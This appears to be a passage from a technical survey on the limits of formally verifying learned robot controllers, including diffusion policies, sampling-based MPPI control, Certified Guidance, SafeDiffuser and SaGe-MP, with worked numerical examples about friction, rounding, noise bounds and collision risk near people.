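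Friction is hard to model even when nothing switches on or off. In the textbook model, the friction force has a fixed size and opposes the motion, so it changes sign as the velocity passes through zero. Its size depends on lubrication, temperature, wear and the material the tool is sliding on. Suppose it is somewhere between 6 and 18 N. A tool under an impedance controller with a stiffness of 800 N/m can then stop up to 2.25 cm short of its rest point, because the spring force at that distance is only 18 N. A correct Lyapunov proof that the tool converges exactly to its rest point in a frictionless model would not hold for the real arm. The double-pendulum benchmark includes a friction coefficient in its equations but sets it to zero.

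The standard remedy is to split f into a known part and an unknown part with a stated bound, as Brunke and colleagues do, and to prove the property for everything within the bound. For friction, this means including all forces from −18 to 18 N in W. The proof then accounts for friction, but it shows only that the tool ends up within about 2 cm of the target, and a wider W makes every reachable set larger. Someone also has to justify the 18 N bound by measurement, because no theorem about the network can establish it.

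### Rounding

The last gap is between the network as a mathematical function and the network as a program. Most verification algorithms model the network with real numbers. A robot's computer uses floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, and rounds after every operation, so the result can depend on the order of the operations. In 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 1 if the computer subtracts first, but 0 if it works from left to right, because near 100 million only every eighth whole number is representable.

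This is enough to break a proof. Consider the controller

u = −0.5 · (ReLU(x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000).

For x in [−1, 1], the ReLU is always active and the large numbers cancel, leaving u = −0.5x. A verifier using real arithmetic will therefore correctly conclude that the deviation halves at each step. On a 32-bit processor, adding x to such a large number changes nothing, so u is always zero and the arm never corrects its deviation. Training is very unlikely to produce such weights by accident, but a proof in real arithmetic doesn't exclude them, and a supplier or an attacker could put them there on purpose.

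Ordinary networks have errors in the last few digits, which matter only near the boundary of a property. Ladner and colleagues had to rewrite the competition's rules because of them. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that violated the stated constraints within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and in principle both were right. Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to meet the constraints exactly, and the organisers compute the output themselves with fixed software versions. If the output misses the constraints by up to 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result can't overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that in such borderline cases, any definition of a valid counterexample depends on the implementation.

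The verifier's own arithmetic also rounds. α,β-CROWN uses 32-bit or 64-bit floating point. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in 2026, say it accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, but they don't claim this for calculations on a graphics card.

For a controller with some margin, rounding is fairly easy to cover. If the computed command differs from the ideal one by at most δ, the two-neuron loop becomes x⁺ = 0.5x + w with |w| ≤ δ, and the deviation settles within 2δ. With δ = 0.0001 cm, this is 0.0002 cm, far below what a robot's sensors could detect. The bound obtained with α = 0 has no margin because it ends exactly at ±1 cm, so an error of any size invalidates it. Anyone who states δ also has to specify the number format, software library and processor for which it holds, and check it again when any of them changes.

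## Why generative models resist verification

Once training ends, a diffusion policy is also a fixed neural controller. If the verifier treats all the random noise as input, the same noise and camera images always give the same action chunk, and bound propagation could in principle cover the whole computation. Nath and colleagues point out that, in practice, generative planners are far too large for this. Several other obstacles would remain even if the network were tiny.

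### Depth

Römer and colleagues ran a diffusion policy on a seven-joint arm. The policy predicted actions in chunks of 16 and executed 6 from each chunk for 33 milliseconds each, so it needed a new chunk every 0.198 seconds. Each chunk took 10 denoising passes through the network. A block-sorting task lasted 25.2 seconds on average, so it required about 127 chunks and 1,270 passes, with later passes depending on the results of earlier ones. Their simulated policy used 100 passes per chunk and replanned about as often, so a task of the same length would take about 12,600 passes.

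A proof about the whole task has to chain all these passes together with the physics of the arm. CORA already had difficulty with the 500 passes of the cart-and-pole benchmark. Small errors compound quickly. If each pass widened the bounds by 1% and nothing in the loop shrank them, they would be 10% wider after one chunk and about 300,000 times as wide after 1,270 passes.

A simple method can give bounds that are far too loose even for a single chunk. In the toy case where −1 means passing an obstacle on the left and +1 means passing it on the right, the four-step sampler always ends between −1 and 1. For starting noise between −4 and 4, interval arithmetic gives bounds of ±5 after the first step, then ±7, ±11 and finally ±23. The cause is the same as in the two-neuron example. Linear bounds are tighter, but they loosen at every unstable neuron, and a denoising network has many unstable neurons.

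### Noise without a bound

The starting noise is Gaussian, so no finite box contains every possible draw. In Römer and colleagues' policy, an action consists of changes to seven joint angles and a gripper opening, so a chunk of 16 actions starts from 128 random numbers. Each number has about a 1 in 15,800 chance of falling outside ±4 standard deviations, so about 0.8% of chunks contain at least one that does. A 25-second task uses 127 chunks and has a 64% chance of including at least one such chunk. A proof that covers only noise within ±4 standard deviations would therefore not cover most of these tasks.

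A wider box covers more draws but loosens the bounds, as the interval bound for the toy sampler shows:

| Noise box | Chunks with a number outside it | 25.2 s tasks with a number outside it | Interval bound in the toy case (true range ±1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±4 | 0.8% | 64% | ±23 |
| ±5 | 0.007% | 0.9% | ±28 |
| ±6 | 0.00003% | 0.003% | ±33 |

An engineer can bound the noise by redrawing any number outside ±4, so that the box contains every draw. This alters fewer than one chunk in a hundred. The number of dimensions is harder to deal with. Even halving each of the 128 ranges just once produces 2^128 boxes, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Some samplers also add fresh noise at every denoising pass, which multiplies the number of random inputs by roughly the number of passes.

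### Images and instructions

A proof also needs a set X of starting situations. For the cart or the pendulum, X is a few ranges of positions and speeds. Römer and colleagues' policy receives the joint angles and the pictures from two cameras, one on the wrist and one beside the robot. At a common resolution, each picture has about 150,000 colour values.

The property needs to hold for every view that these two cameras could have of this workcell, with any person in any posture, but no formula describes that set. The set of all possible pixel values is easy to write down, but almost everything in it is meaningless static. The policy's output on static is arbitrary, so a property that had to hold there would almost certainly fail. A small neighbourhood around one recorded picture is also easy to write down, and verifiers can sometimes handle it, but it doesn't include the same scene after someone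 has rolled up a sleeve or opened a blind.

In 2022, Sydney Katz and colleagues verified image-based controllers by replacing the camera with a generative model that produces images from a few input numbers. The verifier can then split the ranges of those few numbers instead of thousands of pixel values. However, the proof covers only images the model can generate, and someone still has to show that real camera images are among them.

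With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible instructions of ten pieces, far too many to enumerate. Intervals don't help either, because changing one word in an instruction can reverse the behaviour it requires. Nath and colleagues gave a vision-language model two similar prompts for steering a wheeled robot around a table-top scene. One made all food an obstacle. The other exempted a burger and told the robot to drive over it, which changed the safe set S as well as the plan.

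### Several good answers

A generative model can produce both "pass on the left" and "pass on the right". Many verification tools enclose the possible outputs in a convex shape, such as a box or a zonotope, which contains the straight line between any two of its points. If one plan passes a hand 30 cm to the left and another 30 cm to the right, any convex shape that contains both also contains a plan that goes through the middle of the hand. The verifier raises an alarm even if the policy never produces that plan.

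Tighter shapes would not fully solve this, because the alarm may be justified. The usual network layers are continuous, so the plan changes gradually as the noise does. If one noise value gives a path to the left of the hand and another gives a path to the right, then on a flat table, with the start and goal fixed on opposite sides of the hand, some noise values between them must give a path that hits the hand. In three dimensions, the arm can also pass over the hand, so the plans may be able to shift from left to right without a collision, but training doesn't ensure that they do.

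In the toy case, suppose that plans between −0.5 and 0.5 count as unsafe. The 4% of draws that produce these plans have noise values between about −0.05 and 0.05. The claim that plans are safe for every noise value is therefore false, and a sound verifier can't prove it, however much compute it uses. It could prove that all draws outside that noise range are safe, and a sampler restricted to those draws would then be safe too.

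### What training does not exclude

Training minimises an average error over the demonstrations, which makes plans that resemble them likely but sets no limit on any single sample. Giacomarra, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Guidance for Planning with Deep Generative Models*, trained a GAN (generative adversarial network, which produces its output in one pass) on paths that all avoided obstacles and reached a goal. Only 11% of the generated paths did both. In a U-shaped maze, where no training path had hit a wall, 8% of the generated paths kept the required distance from the walls. These were small models, and a better one would probably meet the requirements more often. Testing could measure how much more often, but the result would be an observed rate.

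An explicit limit outside the network can bound the output. Römer and colleagues cap joint speeds at 1.25 to 2 radians per second. Whatever the network produces, a joint capped at the lower speed turns by at most 14° while the robot executes one chunk, and a tool 0.8 m from the joint moves by at most 20 cm. But the reachable set still grows by a metre per second and soon contains everyone within reach of the arm, so a speed cap alone isn't enough to prove that the robot avoids them.

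### Constraints imposed during denoising

Since the sampler builds a plan in several passes, an engineer can intervene between them. The mildest intervention is guidance, which nudges each intermediate plan to reduce a penalty, such as one for being close to a person. Guidance makes violations less common but does not rule them out. For a simulated car that had to turn left at a crossroads, Giacomarra and colleagues' guided GAN met the requirement in 72% of samples, up from 27% without guidance.

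Projection is stricter because, after a denoising pass, it replaces the plan with the nearest one that satisfies the constraints. If the last projection is exact, the finished plan satisfies them too. Finding the nearest plan is easy when the allowed set is convex, but the space around a person is not convex. If a plan passes straight through the person's hand, the nearest allowed plans on the left and right may be equally close. *SAD-Flower* (Huang, Lederer and colleagues, 2025) criticises one projection method, DDAT, for assuming convex constraints, and an earlier method by Römer and colleagues for the heavy computation needed to solve a non-convex problem throughout sampling.

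Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDiffuser*, use barrier functions, but in an unusual role. A barrier condition normally governs how the robot's state changes as the robot moves. Here it governs how the plan changes as the sampler removes noise. Let b(x) be a function that is zero or positive if waypoint x is safe. Each denoising pass moves the waypoint with some velocity u, and the method replaces u with the closest velocity that satisfies

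(db/dx)·u + α(b(x)) ≥ 0,

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. A small optimisation problem, a quadratic program, finds this velocity at each pass.

Suppose a hand is at 0 on a line and waypoints must stay at least 0.3 m away, so b(x) = |x| − 0.3. A noisy waypoint at 0.1 m has b = −0.2. With α(b) = 5b, the condition requires an outward velocity of at least 1. The sampler's own step may be towards the hand, but the correction pushes the waypoint away. If the waypoint moves no faster than required, the violation shrinks as 0.2·e^(−5t), which leaves 1.3 mm at t = 1. A simple condition like this one brings the waypoint arbitrarily close to the safe region but does not guarantee that it arrives in finite time, and sampling has to stop after a fixed number of passes. In their theorem for the basic method, Xiao and colleagues state that the plan becomes safe within finite diffusion time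 "with almost probability 1", and their derivation relies on sufficiently small denoising steps.

The barrier also creates what Xiao and colleagues call local traps. Once a waypoint is safe, it can't become unsafe again during denoising. If our waypoint settles on the right of the hand while its neighbours settle on the left, it can't cross over. They propose two remedies. One relaxes the condition early in denoising and tightens it gradually, with extra denoising passes at the end. The other starts with a lenient safety threshold and raises it to the real one.

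The method's guarantee covers individual waypoints but not the motion between them. When a waypoint is trapped, two consecutive waypoints at −0.4 m and 0.3 m are both safe, but the straight line between them goes through the hand. Xiao and colleagues treat the plan as a list of separate states and leave the motion in between to a lower-level controller with its own barrier functions. Coarse plans have this problem even without a trap. With waypoints 20 cm apart and a safety circle of 15 cm radius, the line between two safe waypoints can reach 3.8 cm into the circle.

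SAD-Flower adds the missing conditions to a flow-matching planner. Its plans contain both states s(k) and actions a(k), and they have to satisfy three requirements: the states are safe, the actions respect limits such as maximum torque, and each state follows from the previous one under the robot's dynamics f. For this last requirement, Huang and colleagues measure the total mismatch

V = ½ Σ ‖s(k) − f(s(k−1), a(k−1))‖²

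and treat it as a Lyapunov function that has to fall to zero during sampling. The jump from −0.4 m to 0.3 m would produce a large V unless the robot really could move that far in one step.

The sampler first runs uncorrected until time T₀, so that the plan can take on a meaningful shape. A quadratic program then adds corrections to the flow. To finish on time, the method requires violations to shrink at a rate φ(t) = c/(1 − t)², which grows without limit as t approaches 1. In continuous time, this brings them to zero exactly at t = 1, but a real sampler takes finite steps. With ten equal steps and c = 1, the last step begins at t = 0.9, where φ = 100. Applied literally to that step, the barrier condition would allow a waypoint 1 cm inside the safe region to end 9 cm outside it. The steps must therefore become smaller towards the end, or the robot has to check the finished plan. Checking a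 single plan is simple because it only requires computing the distances.

No sampler can succeed when no plan satisfies all three requirements. An arm moving at 1 m/s that can brake at 3 m/s² needs 17 cm to stop. If a hand appears 5 cm ahead of it, every plan that obeys the dynamics and the braking limit breaks the safety constraint. The method also requires a known f. Huang and colleagues suggest learning it from data where no accurate simulator exists, as in contact-rich manipulation. The planned states and actions then still satisfy their limits, but the real arm deviates from the planned states by an amount that depends on the learning error. A deviation of a few millimetres can matter when a cobot is pressing a part into place beside someone's fingers.

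Huang and colleagues report that SAD-Flower satisfied all constraints across their benchmarks, and their tests include a dexterous-grasping task. Speed is also a concern for robots that replan every fifth of a second. Römer and colleagues judge that barrier methods inside denoising, including SafeDiffuser and SAD-Flower, require too much computation for anything but offline planning. TU Wien's research project *Diffusion-Based Robot Control Policy with Safety Awareness and Generalization* aims to build barrier functions, Lyapunov functions and passivity directly into the generative process.

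### Certified Guidance

Correcting the plan does not verify the network that generated it. Giacomarra and colleagues apply a network verifier to the generator, then restrict its noise input to values for which the verifier has proved that the plan meets the requirements. They write these requirements in Signal Temporal Logic, a formal language that also defines a score for each plan. The score is positive if the plan meets the requirement, and higher if it does so by a wider margin.

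The method, Certified Guidance, works for one fixed starting condition at a time:

1. Draw a random noise vector and improve it by gradient steps until its plan has a high score.
2. Put a small box around this vector, with a half-width of 0.01.
3. Let the verifier, auto_LiRPA, compute linear bounds for the generator and the requirement together. If every noise vector in the box gives a plan that meets the requirement, enlarge the half-width by 0.005 and check again.
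4. Keep the largest box that passes, and start again elsewhere.
5. From then on, draw noise only from these boxes, with the relative probabilities of the original Gaussian.

In the toy case, a box centred on 0.4 can grow until its lower edge meets the unsafe strip at 0.05, so it covers 0.05 to 0.75. A mirror-image box covers the other side. The restricted sampler passes left and right equally often and never heads for the middle. The two boxes contain 51% of the original draws.

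A box excludes far more of the distribution when there are many dimensions. One that reaches from −1 to 1 standard deviation in each of 128 dimensions contains about 6 × 10⁻²² of the Gaussian's probability. At ±2 the share is 0.3%, and at ±3 it is 71%. A certified generator is correct on everything it can still produce, but unless the boxes are very wide, it can produce only a small fraction of what the original model could. Giacomarra and colleagues preserve the relative likelihood of the remaining noise vectors, but this doesn't restore the behaviours outside the boxes.

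All samples from the certified GANs met the requirement on all four test problems, including a drone flying between buildings. Once the boxes existed, generating 200 correct plans took about half a second, compared with 20 minutes using guidance, which needs a new search for each plan.

Diffusion models were much harder to verify. To make verification feasible, Giacomarra and colleagues used only 6 denoising steps, removed the noise that the sampler normally adds between them, shortened the plans and simplified the requirements. One verification pass took about 120 minutes even then, compared with 2 minutes for a GAN, and building a box takes many passes. Verification was infeasible for the three-dimensional drone problem. The researchers attribute part of the difference between the two models to the size of the noise vector, which in a diffusion model must match the size of the output.

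Verification assumes a fixed starting condition, but every chunk a cobot executes begins with new images and joint angles, so each chunk needs its own boxes. At two hours per pass, a single pass for each of the 127 chunks in the block-sorting task would take ten and a half days, and nobody knows the images in advance. Giacomarra and colleagues leave guarantees across all conditions to future work. Their proofs also cover only the plan, not whether a robot can follow it despite friction and outside pushes.

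### Freezing the plan and verifying the tracker

Nath and colleagues take the generative model out of the proof. Their method, SaGe-MP, treats a sampled plan as just a list of numbers. However those numbers were generated, the verifier only has to show that the robot stays close enough to them.

The procedure starts with a small tracking network that can be used for many plans. At step k it receives the differences between the current state x(k) and the next N points of the plan, p(k+1) to p(k+N), and outputs a command. Training penalises tracking errors and violations of state and command limits. The network has at most 100 neurons, and most experiments use two hidden layers of eight neurons each.

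The generative model then proposes a plan, and a simple test discards it if it hits an obstacle or misses the goal. For each remaining plan, SaGe-MP applies one-shot reachability to the tracker and the robot's physics, typically over 100 steps. The plan's points are constants, and the only uncertain inputs are the starting state and the disturbance at each step, each bounded by a box. auto_LiRPA computes a box that bounds the state at every step. The plan passes if all these boxes lie in the safe set and the last one lies in the goal. SaGe-MP stores the plans that pass in a library with their reachable sets.

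While the robot runs, the generative model produces a plan from the current state. The robot then picks the most similar plan in the library and executes that one instead.

The tool that halves its deviation at each step stays within 2 cm of its plan under pushes of up to 1 cm. A stored plan that passes 10 cm from a hand therefore guarantees a clearance of at least 8 cm, whether it passes on the left or the right. The two plans have separate reachable sets, so no convex shape has to enclose both. The noise is fixed, the proof involves no images, and the verifier handles 100 copies of a 16-neuron network instead of a thousand passes through a much larger one.

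Keeping the tracker small is essential. Nath and colleagues found that larger tracking networks followed plans more accurately but had larger computed reachable sets, because the bounds loosened faster than the behaviour improved. When they tried to bound a planner directly, using one with three hidden layers of 256 neurons, the computed set grew without limit even though the actual trajectories stayed close together.

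| Robot | State variables | Time covered | Starting uncertainty | Computing time per plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot (simulated) | 4 | 10 s | ±1.5 in two position variables | 101 s |
| Quadcopter in a vertical plane (simulated) | 6 | 5 s | ±0.15 m in two position variables | 123 s on average |
| Quadcopter in three dimensions (simulated) | 12 | 5 s | ±0.1 m in three position variables | 36 min |

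In every row, the other state variables, including the speeds, start at exactly known values. The quadrotor in the closed-loop competition had a far larger starting set, and its initial velocities were also uncertain.

For the planar quadcopter, 78.5% of 126 plans from a diffusion model were safe when the robot executed them without feedback, and 94.4% were safe with the tracker. For a flow-matching model, the figures were 68.5% and 81.5% of 108 plans. Plans from a vision-language model were safe in only 16% of 50 trials, even with the tracker. Nath and colleagues report 100% for SaGe-MP in all three cases. Unlike the other figures, this one is backed by a proof for every start and disturbance in the stated boxes, but it covers only the plans that passed. The generative model itself is no safer, because the library only leaves out its bad plans.

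A proof is worth this effort because testing can miss rare failures. A million random simulations of one quadcopter plan produced only seven collisions, so a few thousand would probably have produced none. Computing the reachable set immediately showed an overlap with the obstacle. Such an overlap can be a false alarm, but here the seven collisions confirmed the danger. A learned barrier function trained only on sampled states kept a simulated wheeled robot safe in 46.4% of 1,000 runs.

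Nath and colleagues also tested SaGe-MP on a physical wheeled robot, with Gemini 2.5 Pro producing waypoints from a picture and a prompt. The robot stayed within its computed reachable set. The tracker wasn't trained on plans from a language model, but this doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the verifier checks each plan separately.

### What the detour costs

A robot with a library can execute only the plans the library contains. Nath and colleagues prove that a larger library imitates the generative model better. Suppose a fraction p of the model's plans lies sufficiently close to the plan it now proposes, and all of these can pass verification. Then after C independent draws, the library contains a close match with probability at least 1 − e^(−pC). For p = 1% and a probability of 95%, this takes 300 draws. Verifying them takes about 10 hours at 123 seconds each, or more than a week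 at the rate of the three-dimensional quadcopter. The theorem assumes dynamics without disturbances, but the safety proof doesn't, so a poor match makes the robot behave less like the original model but not less safely.

A wider range of starting states multiplies the work. Nath and colleagues divide the range into cells and verify a plan for each, which they say works best in low dimensions. Suppose that each of an arm's seven joints may start anywhere in a range of one radian, and that each cell covers a fifth of each joint's range. There are then 78,125 cells. If each took as long as the three-dimensional quadcopter, one computer would need more than five years to verify a single task for an arm that starts at rest. Many computers could share the work, but training the tracker also requires differentiable dynamics, which rigid contact violates because the velocity jumps. The published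 tests all use wheeled robots and quadcopters that avoid obstacles, and none involves an arm touching a person.

Using the library also removes some of the feedback that makes diffusion policies useful. Römer and colleagues' policy processes new images every 0.2 seconds and can revise where to grasp. A tracker follows its stored plan to the end and corrects only deviations from it, so if a block slips, the robot continues as though the block were still in the gripper.

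People are the hardest case. When obstacles move, the reachable sets remain valid, and SaGe-MP can compare them with the new layout in about 0.12 seconds. But that comparison assumes the obstacles stay still for the rest of the plan. To account for a person, the safe set has to exclude everywhere the person might reach before the plan ends. A hand that can move at one metre per second could travel five metres during a five-second plan, so practically every plan near a person would fail the check. Certifying a whole plan is therefore of little use near people unless the robot is allowed to abandon the plan partway, which requires a separate proof that it can always stop in time.

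## Controllers that choose actions by random sampling

A robot near people must be able to abandon its plan partway. Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) replans many times a second. Each time, it samples a batch of random plans, blends the better ones into one, executes only the first command, and then starts again from the current positions of the robot and the person.

### One planning step

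MPPI carries a nominal sequence, which is its current best guess at the next commands. One planning step works as follows:

1. Draw M command sequences by adding Gaussian noise to the nominal one.
2. Simulate each sequence from the measured state and add up its cost J.
3. Give sequence i the weight w_i = exp(−J_i/λ) / Σ exp(−J_j/λ).
4. Replace the nominal sequence with the weighted average.
5. Send its first command to the robot, shift the rest forward by one step, and repeat.

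Suppose a batch has three sequences, whose first commands move the tool at 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40 m/s. Their costs are 10, 12 and 20, and the fastest has the highest cost because it brings the tool close to a hand. If the constant λ, called the temperature, is 2, the weights are 73%, 27% and 0.5%, and the tool moves at the weighted average of 0.13 m/s. At λ = 0.5, the lowest-cost sequence gets nearly all the weight and the speed is 0.10 m/s. At λ = 20, the speed is 0.21 m/s, close to the unweighted average of 0.23 m/s.

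The procedure needs no derivatives, so the simulator can include contact, where velocities jump and gradients are useless. The simulations are independent, so a graphics card can run them in parallel.

### Why there is no formula to verify

A trained network without random inputs always gives the same output for the same input, whereas MPPI's command also depends on the noise it draws, on everything inside the simulator, and on how much it can compute in the time available. In *RGB*, Seo, Choi and colleagues (2026) control a simulated humanoid with a version of MPPI that applies each new plan as soon as the planner finishes, on average 280 times a second. The same robot would therefore receive different commands on a busier processor.

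Reusing the same noise at every step would make the controller deterministic, but a verifier would then have to bound every simulated future used to compute each command. *ProxPI* (Im, Lim and Lee, 2026) uses a small batch on a simulated seven-joint arm, but its 32 sequences of 20 steps still put 640 copies of the simulator into the calculation of a single command. The nominal sequence also carries over from one step to the next, so it belongs in the state x.

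### When no sample is safe

If one random sequence in 1,000 avoids the person, a batch of 1,000 contains no safe sequence with probability 0.999^1000, or 37%. For a batch of 4,000, the probability is 1.8%. A controller that plans every 22 milliseconds draws 45 batches a second. If the situation stayed the same and the draws were independent, a controller using batches of 4,000 would draw one without a safe sequence nearly once a second. With about 13,800 samples per batch, this would happen once every six hours.

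One bad batch does not necessarily cause an accident, because the robot executes only the first command before sampling again. But a fixed collision penalty gives no protection in that step. If every sequence in the batch hits the hand and incurs a penalty of a million, MPPI behaves exactly as if there were no penalty, because the common factor exp(−penalty/λ) cancels and leaves the weights unchanged. Penalties that grow with collision depth at least favour the mildest collision. Honda concludes more generally that penalties cannot guarantee that a constraint holds.

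### The average of left and right

Suppose the batch contains 1,000 good sequences of equal cost, about half passing 30 cm to the left of a hand and the rest 30 cm to the right. Their average goes through the hand, and the random split between left and right typically moves it only about 1 cm from the hand's centre. With 4,000 good sequences, that distance falls to about half a centimetre, so drawing more samples fixes the shortage of safe plans but not this failure.

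When the allowed set is convex, any average of allowed samples is also allowed. If every torque that MPPI samples is within the motor's limits, for example, so is the average, and no further check is needed. The set of paths around a hand is not convex, so averaging a path that passes to the left of the hand with one that passes to the right can produce a path that hits it.

In practice, the tie often breaks. Honda describes how a robot far from an obstacle favors neither side at first, and random fluctuations then push it to one side as it gets closer. He warns that this can take too long when the surroundings change quickly. *MOSAIC* (Bodmer, Rickenbach and colleagues, 2026) sorts the finished plans into groups, such as left and right, and averages only within each group. Another remedy is to execute the single best-scoring sequence. Simulating the average before executing it would also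 reveal the problem, but this requires one more simulation and a fallback action for when the average fails.

### What a learned prior changes

Ordinary MPPI searches around its previous solution, but a learned policy can propose a better place to search. Seo and colleagues centre the noise on a walking policy's output, because most random commands to a humanoid's 29 joints would make it fall over. Xue, Kam and colleagues (2026), in *Control-Ready Uncertainty for Trajectory Diffusion*, take the nominal sequence from a diffusion model and also adjust the width of the noise, searching widely where many nearby paths are plausible under the model and narrowly elsewhere. They tested this on a Franka Panda arm picking up and placing objects on a cluttered table.

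A small shift in the centre of the sampling distribution has a large effect on the chance of drawing a safe sequence. If a sequence is safe only when its sideways push exceeds the nominal push by 3.09 standard deviations, 1 in 1,000 draws is safe. A prior that moves the centre one standard deviation towards the safe side raises the share to 1 in 55, so a batch of 1,000 almost always contains a safe sequence. Moving the centre one standard deviation the other way lowers the share to 1 in 46,000, and the batch then has no safe sequence 98% of the time.

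The second case is easy to produce. A policy trained at an empty table will propose the direct route to the workpiece even when a person's forearm lies across it. Nearly all the samples then pass through the forearm, even though the cost function accounts for it.

### Centring on the policy or on the previous solution

Im and colleagues compare two ways to use a policy's proposal. Policy-centred sampling adds noise to the proposal at every planning step. Their own method, ProxPI, adds noise to the previous solution instead and includes a cost term, α‖plan − proposal‖², that pulls the plan towards the proposal without confining the search to it.

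Their analysis explains the difference even for unlimited samples. Near the best command the cost is roughly quadratic, with some curvature h. If the noise has variance r², one MPPI update leaves a fraction

a = λ / (λ + r²h)

of the distance to the best command. Take a = ½ and a policy whose proposed position is 40 cm from the best one. Sampling around the previous solution brings the distance down to 20 cm, then 10, then 5. Policy-centred sampling also gets to 20 cm, but at the next step it goes back to the proposal and gets to 20 cm again. It throws away each correction before the next one can build on it, and extra samples don't change this.

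ProxPI keeps its corrections but has a permanent bias. It settles away from the best command by a fraction 2α/(h + 2α) of the distance between the best command and the proposal. In the example, this error is 3.6 cm when α is a twentieth of h and 20 cm when α is half of h, which is no better than policy-centred sampling. The analysis assumes a quadratic cost and a fixed proposal and best command, so it explains the mechanism but does not bound the error of a moving robot.

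The experiments tested the policies on conditions absent from their training, with a new obstacle for the wheeled robot and the two arms, and a new kind of movement for both legged robots. Im and colleagues ran each simulated task 50 times and scored progress from 0 to 1, giving 0 to any run that hit an obstacle.

| Task | Plain MPPI | Policy-centred | Half the samples around each | ProxPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
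| Wheeled robot, new obstacle | 0.997 | 0.000 | 0.973 | 0.989 |
| Three-joint arm, new obstacle | 0.984 | 0.000 | 0.979 | 0.983 |
| Seven-joint arm, new obstacle | 0.954 | 0.000 | 0.931 | 0.953 |
| Four-legged robot, rearing up | 0.759 | 0.000 | 0.894 | 0.895 |
| Humanoid, squatting | 0.950 | 0.000 | 0.920 | 0.952 |

With a mismatched policy, policy-centred sampling failed completely, and on the three robots with the most joints it stayed at zero for every batch size tested. ProxPI did about as well as plain MPPI and clearly beat it only on the four-legged robot. A mismatched policy is unlikely to help much, so ProxPI's achievement is that the policy did no harm. When the policy suited the task, all seven ways of using it scored between 0.985 and 0.994. The averages obscure a collision that matters for work near people. The wheeled robot scored 0.973 because it collided once in 50 runs, while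 the other 49 averaged 0.993.

On a real seven-joint arm, Im and colleagues used a policy trained to reach a single point, then moved the target 36 cm away. ProxPI reached the new target within six seconds, while the policy-centred controller stayed near the original target.

The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is a common indicator for detecting a bad proposal while the robot is running. It equals M if all M samples have the same weight and 1 if a single sample has all the weight. Im and colleagues blended a good plan with the bad proposal in varying proportions. On the three-joint arm, policy-centred sampling failed in all 50 runs once the bad proposal made up 30% of the blend, yet the effective sample size was still above a quarter of the batch even when the bad proposal made up 70%. A high effective sample size therefore doesn't show that the robot will act correctly. On the simulated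 seven-joint arm, the value was close to 1 for every method, so each command depended on roughly one of 32 random samples.

### Training the prior on the sampler's own plans

Contact makes random search especially wasteful, because most random pushes miss the object or knock it away. In *Generative Models From and For Sampling-Based MPC*, Brudermüller, Hung and colleagues (2025) ran the cross-entropy method (CEM) in simulation with no time limit, then trained a flow-matching model on the plans from successful runs. CEM is a sampling controller related to MPPI, but it refits its Gaussian to the best few samples instead of weighting all of them.

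At run time, half of the 32 sampled plans come from the flow-matching model and half from the cross-entropy method (CEM). The robot executes the single best-scoring plan, which avoids averaging plans that go left with plans that go right.

| Task | CEM | MPPI | Model alone | Model and CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 85% | 62% | 99.2% | 99.8% |
| Pushing a K-shaped block, no retraining | 55% | 34% | 89% | 96% |
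| Four-legged robot pushing a chair around an obstacle | 33% | 57% | 18–22% | 79–83% |
| The same, with a cost for hitting the obstacle | 27% | 30% | 3% | 56% |

The model is valuable here, but on the chair it works only with the online search. About two thirds of the plans the robot chose there came from CEM.

On the real robot, the combined method succeeded in 12 of 20 trials and CEM in 1 of 10. Brudermüller and colleagues stopped the CEM trials early because the robot kept damaging itself, for instance by running into the obstacle, even though the cost function penalised this. Some of the combined method's failures came from the simulator, which mispredicted the chair's motion when the real chair's wheels failed to roll. Simulating contact also took most of the computing time and limited the robot to five plans a second, so a hand moving at one metre per second would travel 20 cm between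 plans.

### What can be proved

Theorems about sampling controllers differ in how much of a task they cover and in what they require of the simulator:

| Kind of result | What it limits | Coverage | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence | Distance from the best plan, given unlimited samples | One planning step | Must be exact for the plan to be best on the real robot |
| Finite-sample error bound | Error from drawing only M samples | One planning step | Concerns the computation only |
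| Closed-loop stability | Distance of the robot from its target | A whole run, under strong assumptions | Must be exact, or linear with known noise |
| PAC bound | Expected cost, probability of a violation | One planning horizon | Must have the right randomness |
| Chance constraint | Probability that a plan violates a limit | One planning horizon | Unknown parameters must follow the assumed distribution |
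| Barrier condition on the final command | Every later state | A whole task, if an allowed command always exists | Must be right up to a stated error |

*Finite sample guarantees of MPPI* (Lei, Nešić and Pu, 2026) proves that MPPI with unlimited samples approaches the best plan as the temperature falls to zero. The theorem assumes that there is only one best plan and that the prior gives some probability to every neighbourhood of it. It therefore doesn't cover the case in which averaging is dangerous, such as when the robot can pass a hand equally well on either side. The cost may have kinks but no jumps, which rules out a fixed penalty that switches on at contact.

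For a finite batch, they show that with probability at least 1 − δ the error in the averaged sequence is at most

4·u_max·√( d·(1 + χ²) / (M·δ) ).

u_max is the largest command, and d is the number of values in a sequence. χ² measures how far the weighted distribution is from the one that supplied the samples, and it is zero if all costs are equal. For seven joints and 20 steps, d is 140. The formula then requires 4.5 million samples to keep the error below a tenth of u_max with 95% probability, even when χ² = 0. If only one sample in 1,000 is safe and penalties rule out the others, 1 + χ² is at least 1,000 and the requirement rises to at least 4.5 billion. The bound is a worst case and the real error is probably far smaller, but the bound can't serve as evidence for a controller that draws 32 samples.

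The 95% also applies to only one planning step. A 25-second task with a new plan every 22 milliseconds has 1,136 steps, so about 57 of them could exceed the error limit. Keeping the total risk at 5% means allowing each step a risk of only 0.0044%, which multiplies the required samples by 1,136. *Semi-global Convergence and Finite-Sample Error Bounds for Model Predictive Path Integral Control* (2026) divides the permitted risk among successive updates in this way and derives an explicit number of samples needed to reach a given accuracy.

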